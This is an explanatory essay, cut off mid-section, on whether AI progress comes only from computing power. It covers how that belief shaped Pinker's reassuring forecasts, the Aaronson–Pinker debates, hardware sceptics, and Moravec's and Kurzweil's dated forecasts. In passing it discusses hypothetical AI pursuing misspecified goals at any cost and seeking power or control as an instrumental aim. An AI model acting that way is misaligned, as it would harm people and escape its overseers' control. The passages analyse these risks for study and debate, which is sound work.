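# How the belief that AI progress is only computing power shaped forecasts of AI risk, and how those forecasts fared

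## What it means to say that AI progress is only computing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as recognising an object or writing a paragraph. The field has moved quickly since about 2010, mostly through a family of methods called deep learning. One common but disputed explanation is the hardware-only view, which holds that recent AI progress comes from more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system) rather than from new ideas.

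Commentators drew opposite forecasts from this view. Some concluded that progress would soon stall and that any serious danger from AI was remote. Others concluded that progress would continue until machines matched people, and that it was possible to estimate when.

### Networks, parameters, data and compute

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "camel", by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, and the University of Houston's *Backpropagation* describes these strengths to lay readers as millions of adjustable knobs. The program sets the knobs itself during training. It measures the error in the network's answer for an example, and a procedure called back-propagation (an application of the chain rule from calculus) works out which way to turn each knob to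 make the error slightly smaller. The program turns them all a little and moves on to the next example. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

The knobs are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet, a network with about 60 million parameters that they entered in a 2012 image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), describes GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

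Data are the examples a network learns from. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled. GPT-3 needed no labels, because its task was to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. It trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. The amount of data needed depends on the network's size, because a large network with too few examples tends to memorise them and do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting.

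Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. For each token, GPT-3 performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations, which makes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. AlexNet was trained in five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or roughly half a million times as much as AlexNet.

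A trained model also uses computation each time it produces an answer, which is called test-time compute. Scaling means improving a model by giving it more compute, parameters and data while keeping the method much the same.

### Why the hardware-only view was plausible

The main AI methods of the 2010s were decades old. In a lecture for Serious Science, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates back-propagation to between 1960 and 1970. The first experiments on affordable desktop computers came in the mid-1980s, by which time computers had become 10,000 times faster per dollar. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, says that the core ideas behind these networks have not changed substantially since the 1980s. It attributes most of the improvement from 1986 to 2015 to larger datasets and to larger networks, which faster computers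 and better software made possible. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) made the same observation for a general audience, tracing nearly every well-known AI advance to a breakthrough three decades old.

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained the plainest kind of network with ordinary back-propagation, leaving out the refinements that other groups had added over the previous decade. They ran the training on a graphics card, which was about 40 times faster than a standard processor. Their best network had 12 million parameters and misread 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits, an error rate of 0.35% against a previous record of 0.39%. Training took 114 hours. It would have taken about half a year on a standard processor, which explains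 why nobody had tried it. The group concluded that hardware progress "may be more important" than advances in algorithms and software, though they expected methods that combined the two to prevail.

Later results fitted the pattern. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply by waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. GPT-3 kept nearly the same design as GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues describe the change as "relatively straightforward scaling up". Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 notable systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards.

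Sevilla and colleagues also point out that networks at least as large as AlexNet existed in the early 2000s, and that researchers were training networks on graphics cards by 2005 or 2006. Large networks and fast chips were therefore available some years before AlexNet's 2012 result, but collections of millions of labelled images were not. A supporter of the hardware-only view can fairly reply that the view was always about data as well.

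### Necessary, largest, only

People who say that AI progress is "just compute" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The weakest version of the claim is that faster computers were necessary for the advances of the 2010s to happen when they did. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the digit experiment establishes it for one case.

A stronger claim is that compute was the largest cause. The textbook chapter supports something close to this, though it also names data and network size as causes. Martin Ford makes a similar claim in *Rule of the Robots* (2021). He concedes that the algorithms improved but calls bigger networks on faster hardware the "primary driver" of the decade's progress. Testing the claim requires measuring how much each cause contributed, which is hard to do.

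The strongest claim, that compute was the only cause, is false even in the cases its supporters cite. The record on handwritten digits depended on artificially distorted training images, a technique that dated from 2003. AlexNet depended on a simpler rule for each unit's output, the rectified linear unit. In one test, a network with this rule reached a set level of accuracy six times faster than one with the old rule, and the AlexNet paper said that experiments with such large networks would not have been possible without it. AlexNet's training also used shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers at each step. When either measure was left out, the network overfitted badly, and more compute would have been little use because it was already memorising its examples.

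Researchers compare ideas with hardware on one scale. A method that trains a network six times faster has the same effect, for that network, as six times the hardware. The research group Epoch AI defines software progress as the reduction in training compute needed to reach the same ability with better algorithms or data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although many estimates of it include better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained. By 2020, software progress had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*.

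Epoch AI acknowledges a weakness in this accounting. Some methods save more compute the larger the training run, so their full value appears only in large runs. The result then depends on both the method and the hardware, and no division of credit between them is quite right. Whether data preparation counts as "more data" or as an idea is also a matter of convention. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a filter to favour pages resembling good reference text, removed near-duplicates, and cut 45 terabytes of raw text to 570 gigabytes.

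Even the best-known argument for compute, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), attributes AI progress to more than computing power. It reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first tried to encode what experts know, and each time a cruder approach with far more calculation did better. But researchers had to find these successful approaches, chiefly search and learning. Sutton writes that computing power became plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use".

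### The second premise

Even if the strongest claim were true, it would not be enough to predict future progress, because it describes only what caused past progress. A forecast also requires an assumption about future computing power, which commentators often left unstated.

One possibility is that the rapid growth in compute cannot last. In a 2019 interview that Ford quotes, Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, said that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and that nobody could afford this for long. Sevilla and colleagues summarise two papers that made similar arguments. In 2020, Thompson and others found that the compute needs of deep learning were growing faster than hardware could improve. In 2022, Lohn and Musser judged the trend unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty.

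Another objection is that real intelligence needs understanding, which no amount of compute supplies. The psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, has argued along these lines. Ford gives the example of a program that played the video game Breakout at a superhuman level but failed when testers moved the paddle a few pixels up the screen. Ford took this to show that the network had no notion of a paddle as an object, and thought it very unlikely that more layers and faster hardware would give it one.

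Either premise implies that progress will stall. To conclude that the danger is remote, one must also assume that systems of the present kind, scaled as far as they will go, cannot do serious harm. That assumption could be false if progress stalls at a high level of ability.

The opposite premise is that compute will keep growing and is enough for AI to keep improving. If so, one can estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability from how much compute that level requires and how fast compute grows. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the essayist Gwern reasoned this way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks.

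Both the stall and the date are sensitive to that growth rate. A ceiling or target a thousand times above today's largest training run is about ten doublings away. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, which would put ten doublings less than three years away. Sevilla and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of about ten months for the largest models, with a wide margin of error, which would put them more than eight years away. Lohn and Musser used the faster figure, which makes any ceiling arrive sooner. A forecaster who used it to predict when a target would be reached would have been too early by the same amount.

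What happens when compute runs out also depends on how strongly one holds the first premise. Progress stops if compute is its only cause, but if compute is merely the largest cause, progress slows and researchers have more reason to look for better methods. Ford expected the second outcome. He thought that any AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest after disappointed hopes, would be mild, and that the end of easy scaling would set off an "idea explosion". Better methods would bring forward the dates that forecasters set, unless some missing idea turned out to be indispensable, in which case no date can be forecast from compute alone.

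### Scoring a forecast

Much of what commentators said about AI cannot be judged right or wrong, but some of it can be tested. Pesenti's interview contains both kinds of statement. "At some point we're going to hit the wall" has no date and doesn't describe the wall, and Pesenti then added that in many ways the field had already hit it, so no event could count against the claim. But he also said that an experiment then cost seven figures and would never cost nine or ten. A single training run costing more than 100 million dollars would prove that wrong, though nothing could prove it right because it has no end date.

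A forecast can be scored as right or wrong only if it says what will happen and by when. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* includes a guess that models with 10 trillion parameters would solve WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The guess meets half of this standard, because it sets a clear threshold but ties it to model size rather than a year. Authors mean different things by AGI, so each forecast of it should be judged by its author's definition. If a forecaster gave a probability, a single miss is only weak evidence against the forecast.

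A forecast also has to be compared with a rival forecast. Krizhevsky and his co-authors expected image recognition to improve with faster chips, but somebody who attributed all progress to new ideas would also have expected improvement, so the improvement alone doesn't support one view over the other. Comparisons are informative when two views led to different predictions for the same date. When nobody stated a rival forecast, the simplest substitute is to assume that the existing trend continues.

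A failed forecast does not show which of its premises was wrong. Someone might have predicted that AI progress would stall by 2025 because it came only from computing power, and computing power would stop growing. If progress did not stall, computing power may have kept growing, or new methods may have driven progress instead. Telling these explanations apart requires separate evidence of how much computing power grew and how much new methods contributed.

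## The view that faster chips bring no understanding, so danger is remote

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, gave the best-known version of the reassuring argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his defence of reason, science and progress. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is an authorised excerpt from the book's chapter on threats to humanity. The passage contains several arguments that are easy to conflate when summarising it, so the exact wording matters.

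### The argument in *Enlightenment Now*

Pinker describes intelligence as a collection of "gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. He rejects the idea that it is a single quantity that animals have a little of, people more, and a future machine far more. Recognising faces and simulating the climate require different knowledge, and any real person or machine has to gather it by dealing with the world one domain at a time.

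Pinker writes that "understanding does not obey Moore's Law" (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). He argues that knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster can't replace the testing. Reading the whole internet wouldn't be enough either, in his view, because its data are finite and there is infinitely more to know.

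He then grants that the 2010s produced systems that drive cars, caption photographs and beat people at Go. But he attributes these advances to "the brute-force power of faster chips and bigger data", not to a better understanding of how intelligence works. This is the hardware-only view in its strongest form. As evidence of what the systems lacked, he cites a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a game-playing program that could not cope with a slight change in the scoring rules.

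Pinker concludes that hype has misled people into thinking AGI is "just around the corner". He calls the concept "barely coherent" and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has a project to build one. It is slightly wrong to say he predicts that AGI is far off, because he gives no date and doubts that there is any such thing. The passage therefore contains few predictions that can be checked. He expected the programs to get better, and he saw no signs of "foom", the scenario in which a machine rapidly redesigns itself into something far more capable.

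The argument uses "understanding" in two senses. The sentence about Moore's Law refers to the machine's knowledge of the world, and the sentence about chips refers to the engineers' knowledge of how intelligence works. Engineers who don't know how intelligence works could still build a machine that has knowledge of the world. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and Pinker accepts the comparison. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Steven Pinker*, 2018) that natural selection had done a kind of engineering on our brains, and that a silicon system could in principle do what a brain does. He denied that the "sheer size of a neural network" would give it structure and knowledge. His case therefore depends on a claim about what training cannot produce, and the fact that past progress came from hardware supports that claim only indirectly.

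Pinker also makes arguments that don't depend on his claim about chips. He says a superintelligent machine would have no reason to want power, because wanting is separate from thinking, and people combine the two only because they evolved by competition. He also says such a machine could not improve itself at will. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that a machine with a brilliant design for a faster processor would still need someone to build the factory, supply the energy and import the materials.

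### Self-driving cars as evidence of safety

In February 2018 Pinker said on a Wired podcast that if Elon Musk were serious about the AI threat, he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter that general AI differs from a car because it has "a million times more compute power" and an open-ended goal (Morris 2018). Musk thus used computing power to distinguish dangerous AI from other AI, while Pinker treated it as a reason not to expect dangerous AI.

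Pinker gave his full answer to Fridman later that year. He said that the people who designed cars to go fast also installed brakes. He argued that a self-driving car told to take the shortest route to the airport does not drive there in a straight line, mowing down people and fences, because nobody means that by the shortest route. In his view, intelligent systems weigh many constraints at once, and he thought this would be even more true of general AI than of cars.

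The argument concerns accidents in which an AI told to make paper clips or cure cancer pursues that goal at the expense of everything else. Pinker thinks these scenarios are self-defeating because they depend on designers who are brilliant enough to build a machine that can cure cancer but too foolish to specify what they mean by a cure. The machine must also be clever enough to find the cure but unable to work out that a cure shouldn't kill the patients.

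The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, pointed out that this conflicts with the rest of the argument. If intelligence is a set of tools, wholly separate from goals, then great intelligence could serve a goal that looks insane to us. A machine might understand exactly what its makers meant without aiming to do it. Aaronson adds that people have often used great intelligence for base or bizarre ends.

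Commenters gave a similar reply to the claim that machines would not want power. One, in the forum discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), was surprised that Pinker showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal. On this view, a system could seek control without any love of domination. John Lawrence Aspden, commenting on Aaronson's blog, gave the example of an altruist who wants to end poverty and would find it much easier as unchallengeable dictator of the world.

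Self-driving cars are good evidence about similar systems. Their engineers can list most of what a car must avoid, and can let it fail in tests with a person ready to take over. Even so, Pinker wrote in the book that "we're still not ready to loose self-driving cars on city streets". If one narrow, familiar task took that long to make safe, the example offers limited reassurance about a machine that can act in many more ways.

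In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker argues that prophets of technological doom ignore the norms and institutions that keep technology in check. Over the twentieth century, rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed regulations, devices and designs. He sees no reason why engineers would drop this habit and give untested machines control of the physical world.

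This is probably the best part of his case, since it relies on a long and well-measured record. But the method only works when accidents are small enough to survive and frequent enough to count, and nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended civilisation. In his review, Aaronson objects that people did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and that a dangerous AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code. Pinker told Fridman that building nuclear weapons was "a massive mistake", but he thinks comparing them with AI is misleading because their whole purpose is to destroy.

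Pinker also cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that AI is ordinary engineering, with safety included. The remark can equally mean that AI research should include safety but does not yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) presents a debate on AI's possible existential threat in which Russell took the opposite side from Pinker.

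### The comparison with Y2K

In a newspaper adaptation of the same chapter, Pinker called annihilation by AI one of several threats that strike him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". Programmers had stored years as two digits, and in the 1990s computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 machines would read the date as 1900 and fail. Forecasts included plane crashes and reactor meltdowns. The world spent about 100 billion dollars on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker's best evidence that the alarm was false, and that the repairs were not what prevented disaster, is that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either.

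In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, checked Pinker's account of Y2K against its source. Pinker's endnote cites a short New York Times article and an accompanying video. According to the article, much of the concern about Y2K was overblown, but some of it was legitimate. The video reports the US Senate's finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30%. It also credits the Y2K work with helping financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pinker mentions none of this. Torres also wrote to Eric Zencey, whom Pinker quotes on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey replied that the quotation was accurate but taken completely out of context.

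Torres shows that Pinker used his source selectively but does not answer the point about the countries that did nothing, so Y2K may still have been mostly a false alarm. Either way, it is a weak guide to AI, because Y2K was a known defect with a known repair and a fixed date, and people knew within a night who was right. Pinker himself says the episode doesn't prove that all such warnings are false, only that people are prone to technological panics.

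Torres also disputes Pinker's description of these catastrophes as highly improbable, citing an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. That figure covers extinction from any cause, and the respondents had chosen to study catastrophe. Pinker's objection that such numbers only reflect the assessor's confidence applies to the survey, but also to his own low estimate. Torres adds that humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a record that included extinction.

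Torres pursued the dispute in the magazine Salon, and Pinker replied in January 2019, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*.

### The argument over GPT-3

GPT-3 was a good test of Pinker's view because OpenAI had made it mainly by enlarging an existing design. In June 2022 Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange with Pinker about what GPT-3 showed.

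Aaronson once held a position close to Pinker's. The blog post *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which he admits that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He knew the thesis, which he associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that human-level AI would emerge once machines had as many computing cycles as the brain, but he thought it was one of the stupidest he'd ever heard. He used to argue that computing cycles were not pixie dust, and that finding out what to do with them might take centuries or millennia of research.

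Pinker had good evidence that the human mind does not work like GPT-3. By his count, the model needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. His figure overstates GPT-3's training text, but the model still needed far more language than a child does. Children also seem to need social interaction to learn to speak, since hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up speech from radio and television.

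Pinker also asked whether enlarging such models would lead to AGI. He admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do, but he did not accept this as a step towards general intelligence, a concept he called meaningless. He doubted that bigger models would stop making silly mistakes, because he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one.

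Aaronson thought the two sides agreed on most of the facts and differed in emphasis. Both held that GPT-3 was astonishing, that it had refuted confident predictions, and that it was a text predictor that did not model the world as people do. Their real disagreement was over whether "superintelligence" means anything. Aaronson had no definition, so he gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later.

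Pinker replied that speed helps little in science. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a constant speed-up extends the search only slightly. For example, if each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories to check, a searcher a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time, because ten doublings make 1,024. Scientists also have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials, which faster thinking doesn't speed up.

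The arithmetic is right, but Aaronson answered that it doesn't apply to his example. Einstein did not search blindly, and a copy of him would have the same talent for shortcuts even at normal speed. Mateus Araújo, another commenter, thought that the theory Einstein needed for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough Einstein could have had the result 43 years early without any new experiments. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was less impressed. He suggested that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 a thousandfold would produce thousands of mediocre papers. His objection limits what speed can do for an ordinary mind, but it does little to show that speed wouldn't help a machine that starts out as good as Einstein.

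Aaronson and Pinker also differed in what they would accept as evidence. Aaronson named abilities to watch for by the end of the decade: useful representations of the outside world, the rejection of absurd premises, the avoidance of self-contradiction, and original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses. Pinker said that even a future GPT free of all the known blunders would not show that AGI was near. He did name facts that would bear on the question of human language, such as how much data a learner needs, but no improvement in performance could have counted against what he said that June about the approach of AGI.

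Pinker gave some ground the next month. In Aaronson (2022), *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he accepted that one could define superintelligence and even recognise it on sight, as one would recognise Superman, but he thought it was not physically realisable. Evidence could disprove that claim, and Aaronson thought it implausible. He argued that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a shortage of energy had all limited the human brain, and that nothing suggested it was near the physical maximum.

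### How far Pinker's view moved

Pinker revised his account of AI several times between 2018 and 2023 but kept his conclusion. In *Enlightenment Now*, he attributed "the advances" of the 2010s to chips and data. In his *Possible Minds* essay, he attributed only "many of the successes" to them, which allows that others may have come from new ideas. He also dropped his remark that there were no projects to build an AGI, and listed the conditions current systems were limited to, including enormous training sets, an unchanging environment and no need for stepwise or abstract reasoning.

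Pinker (2019), in *Enlightenment Wars*, came closer to a forecast. He wrote that many AI experts believed deep learning had "hit a wall" and that future advances would need new kinds of algorithm, probably with explicit representations of knowledge. He named Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators. This added a premise the hardware argument had lacked in 2018, that doing more of the same would stop producing advances. He still called AGI that displaces humans "a sci-fi fantasy".

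In a February 2023 interview for the Harvard Gazette, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker conceded he would not have guessed that a system trained on statistical patterns could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. For 25 years he had opened his psychology course with examples of common sense that defeated the best AI, and he had been "terrified" that ChatGPT would make that lecture obsolete. The lecture was not quite obsolete, because ChatGPT still made mistakes of common sense. Told that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon, it answered that nobody had specified. Eight months earlier Pinker had remarked that nobody used GPT-3 for legal briefs, but he now thought a language model might draft a will or a divorce agreement as easily as an expensive lawyer.

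None of this changed his view of AGI. When reminded that OpenAI's stated goal was to build one, he called the idea incoherent, "like a 'general machine' is incoherent". He doubted that the systems would improve exponentially, and he expected that we would probably always have devices that outperform people at some challenges but not others. He set no deadline for that expectation, which is the closest he came to a testable long-range forecast.

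Later evidence points the same way, but it is thin. Hanania introduces an email exchange in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* by counting Pinker among the smartest "anti-doomers" alive. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), the journalist Michael Moynihan described a conversation with Pinker in June 2024 as covering "the moral panic around AI", but the phrase was Moynihan's, not Pinker's.

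In 2022 Pinker listed mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and deception as real dangers of AI, each needing its own remedy. But he called the danger to human survival fanciful.

### If the hardware runs out

Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of understanding. They accept that computing power drives AI but argue that there will soon be little more of it to add. Several of them are close to the AI safety community and share many of its concerns.

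Their case begins with the slowing improvement of chips. For decades engineers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionately less power, to make chips faster without overheating them. That rule no longer holds. Moore's Law has also slowed. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said transistor counts were doubling closer to every two and a half years than every two. The remaining option is to use many processors at once, but Amdahl's Law limits the gain. If 5% of a job has to run step by step, adding processors can't make the whole job more than 20 times faster.

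Forecasts depend heavily on how much Moore's Law slows. Doubling every two years multiplies computing power about a thousandfold in twenty years. Doubling every four years multiplies it only 32-fold, and if doubling stops, there is no gain. A forecaster who assumes that Moore's Law will merely slow down may think the assumption is cautious and still greatly overestimate future computing power.

Better algorithms and more data could make up the difference, but the sceptics expect too little improvement from either. Algorithms for sorting, a standard computing problem, made their largest gains within a few years in the 1950s and improved little afterwards. Language models already train on much of the useful text on the internet, and each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who commented on Aaronson's post, estimated that the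 total cost of training rises with the square of a model's size, so a model 100 times larger costs 10,000 times as much to train.

The weak point in this view is the assumption that compute grows only as fast as chips improve. At the six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues measured, training compute grew 16-fold every two years. Moore's Law accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of eight had to come from more chips, chips better suited to the work, and longer runs. So a slower Moore's Law does not by itself stop compute from growing, but it makes growth more expensive, and money and electricity become the limits.

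Amdahl's Law is also less of an obstacle than it looks. Brains run on slow cells working in parallel, so intelligence doesn't need a fast serial processor. The sceptics reply that an adult brain is a finished product, and that the evolution that designed it was highly serial. But people keep learning every day with the same parallel cells, so at least some learning doesn't need long chains of serial steps.

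The hardware argument is most convincing against sudden, runaway self-improvement, its usual target, and weaker as a reason to think AI is safe. In one version, AI levels off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who has memorised all human knowledge. Many copies of such a machine, running faster than a person, would be close to Aaronson's example of superintelligence.

### Distance and the size of a risk

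Suppose Pinker and the hardware sceptics are right and AGI is many decades away. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in 2080 would still matter as much as the same chance in 2030, unless the people alive in 2080 matter less. A later date gives more time to prepare, but how reassuring that is depends on how long preparation takes, which nobody knows. If making such systems safe took forty years of research, a danger thirty years away would already be urgent.

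In 2018, Fridman put a version of this argument to Pinker, attributing to the writer Sam Harris the view that we should worry now because we do not know when AI will become a threat to human existence. Pinker asked what the threat was. He said he had never seen a scenario plausible enough to deserve much brainpower, and he argued that people have a limited "worry budget", which pandemics, nuclear war and climate change could easily fill.

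Distance does bear on priorities, and Aaronson agreed with Pinker to that extent. In his 2018 review he accepted that AI could be a threat but ranked it below others that were "much more imminent". It is also hard to make a machine safe before anyone can describe it. But Pinker does not dismiss other dangers for being distant. In the same chapter he counts asteroid tracking among the technologies that could save humanity, though he files it under "hypothetical disasters far in the future". He treats AI differently because he believes the threat from asteroids is real and does not believe the same of AI.

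By 2022 Aaronson was taking a year away from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That July he asked Pinker whether he was predicting that machines able to do everything important better than people were thousands of years away, or whether he thought they might come this century but were no cause for worry because a tool that can do everything is still a tool. Evidence about chips and data is relevant only to the first claim.

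## The view that compute is enough, so the arrival of AGI can be dated

Aaronson's question to Pinker was partly about when AGI would arrive, and a small group of forecasters had been proposing dates since the 1970s. They extrapolated the growth of computing power to the level they thought a human mind needs. They disagreed about how hard it would then be to turn the hardware into intelligence.

### Moravec's comparison with the retina

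Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to the method through his work in the early 1970s on stereoscopic vision, which judges depth from two camera images. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time, so it could not do the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

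In 1974, Moravec wrote up his first estimate of the brain's computing power, a trillion operations per second. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could reach that in about ten years by wiring together a million single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s, he was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs. Neither project happened. He then turned from what a determined government could build to when the necessary computing power would become cheap.

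Later writers quote the answer he gave in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which put the brain's computing power at ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. His later essay *The Universal Robot* equates this to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He wrote in the book that if prices kept falling at the same rate, a 10-million-dollar supercomputer would have this power before 2010 and a 1,000-dollar personal computer by 2030. In 2004 he remembered the second forecast as a 10,000-dollar machine by about 2020 or 2030.

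In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) calculates the computing power needed to match the brain. He starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or motion in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so by this estimate matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second.

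Moravec checked this against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that matched a general-purpose computer running at three trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

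The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because a machine costing 20 million dollars was more valuable for running physics simulations than for imitating one person, when millions of people were available for less. He therefore based his forecast on when a 1,000-dollar computer would match the brain. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that pace, home computers would reach the target before 2030. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had risen tenfold since 1988, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The date hardly moved, because prices had fallen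 faster than he expected.

These dates are for hardware, and Moravec relied on the history of AI to argue that intelligence would follow. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about one million instructions per second, because researchers used the gains to get cheaper machines for more groups. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Moravec (1998) concludes in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. This history is good evidence that too little hardware holds AI back, but much weaker evidence that enough hardware brings success.

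Moravec gave a later date for the machines themselves. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from the end of the 1990s, he expected a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Simpler robots would come first, starting around 2010 with one as able as a lizard, followed by one as able as a mouse and then one as able as a monkey. He said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers matched the whole brain, because brains must then have some ability that computers lack.

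The hardware forecasts did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations per second, meeting the 1988 supercomputer forecast years early. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions, Gwern calls the 1988 forecast for cheap computers "remarkably accurate" and asks Moravec whether human-level AI by 2040 now looks early, late or on time.

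Moravec's calculation covers only running a brain that has already learned. A neural network has to be trained first, which takes far more computation than answering a question. Moravec expected factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, to do the training once and copy the results into every machine, but he left the cost of training out of his dates. The relevant price is what one organisation will pay once for training, which can be far more than the price of a home computer. Forecasters did not build a detailed model around that price until 2020.

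### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. He believed that technological progress accelerates, an idea he called the Law of Accelerating Returns. In an article for Scientific American, he wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s, and later every year.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He forecast that 1,000 dollars would buy that much computing power around 2023, and one cent would around 2037.

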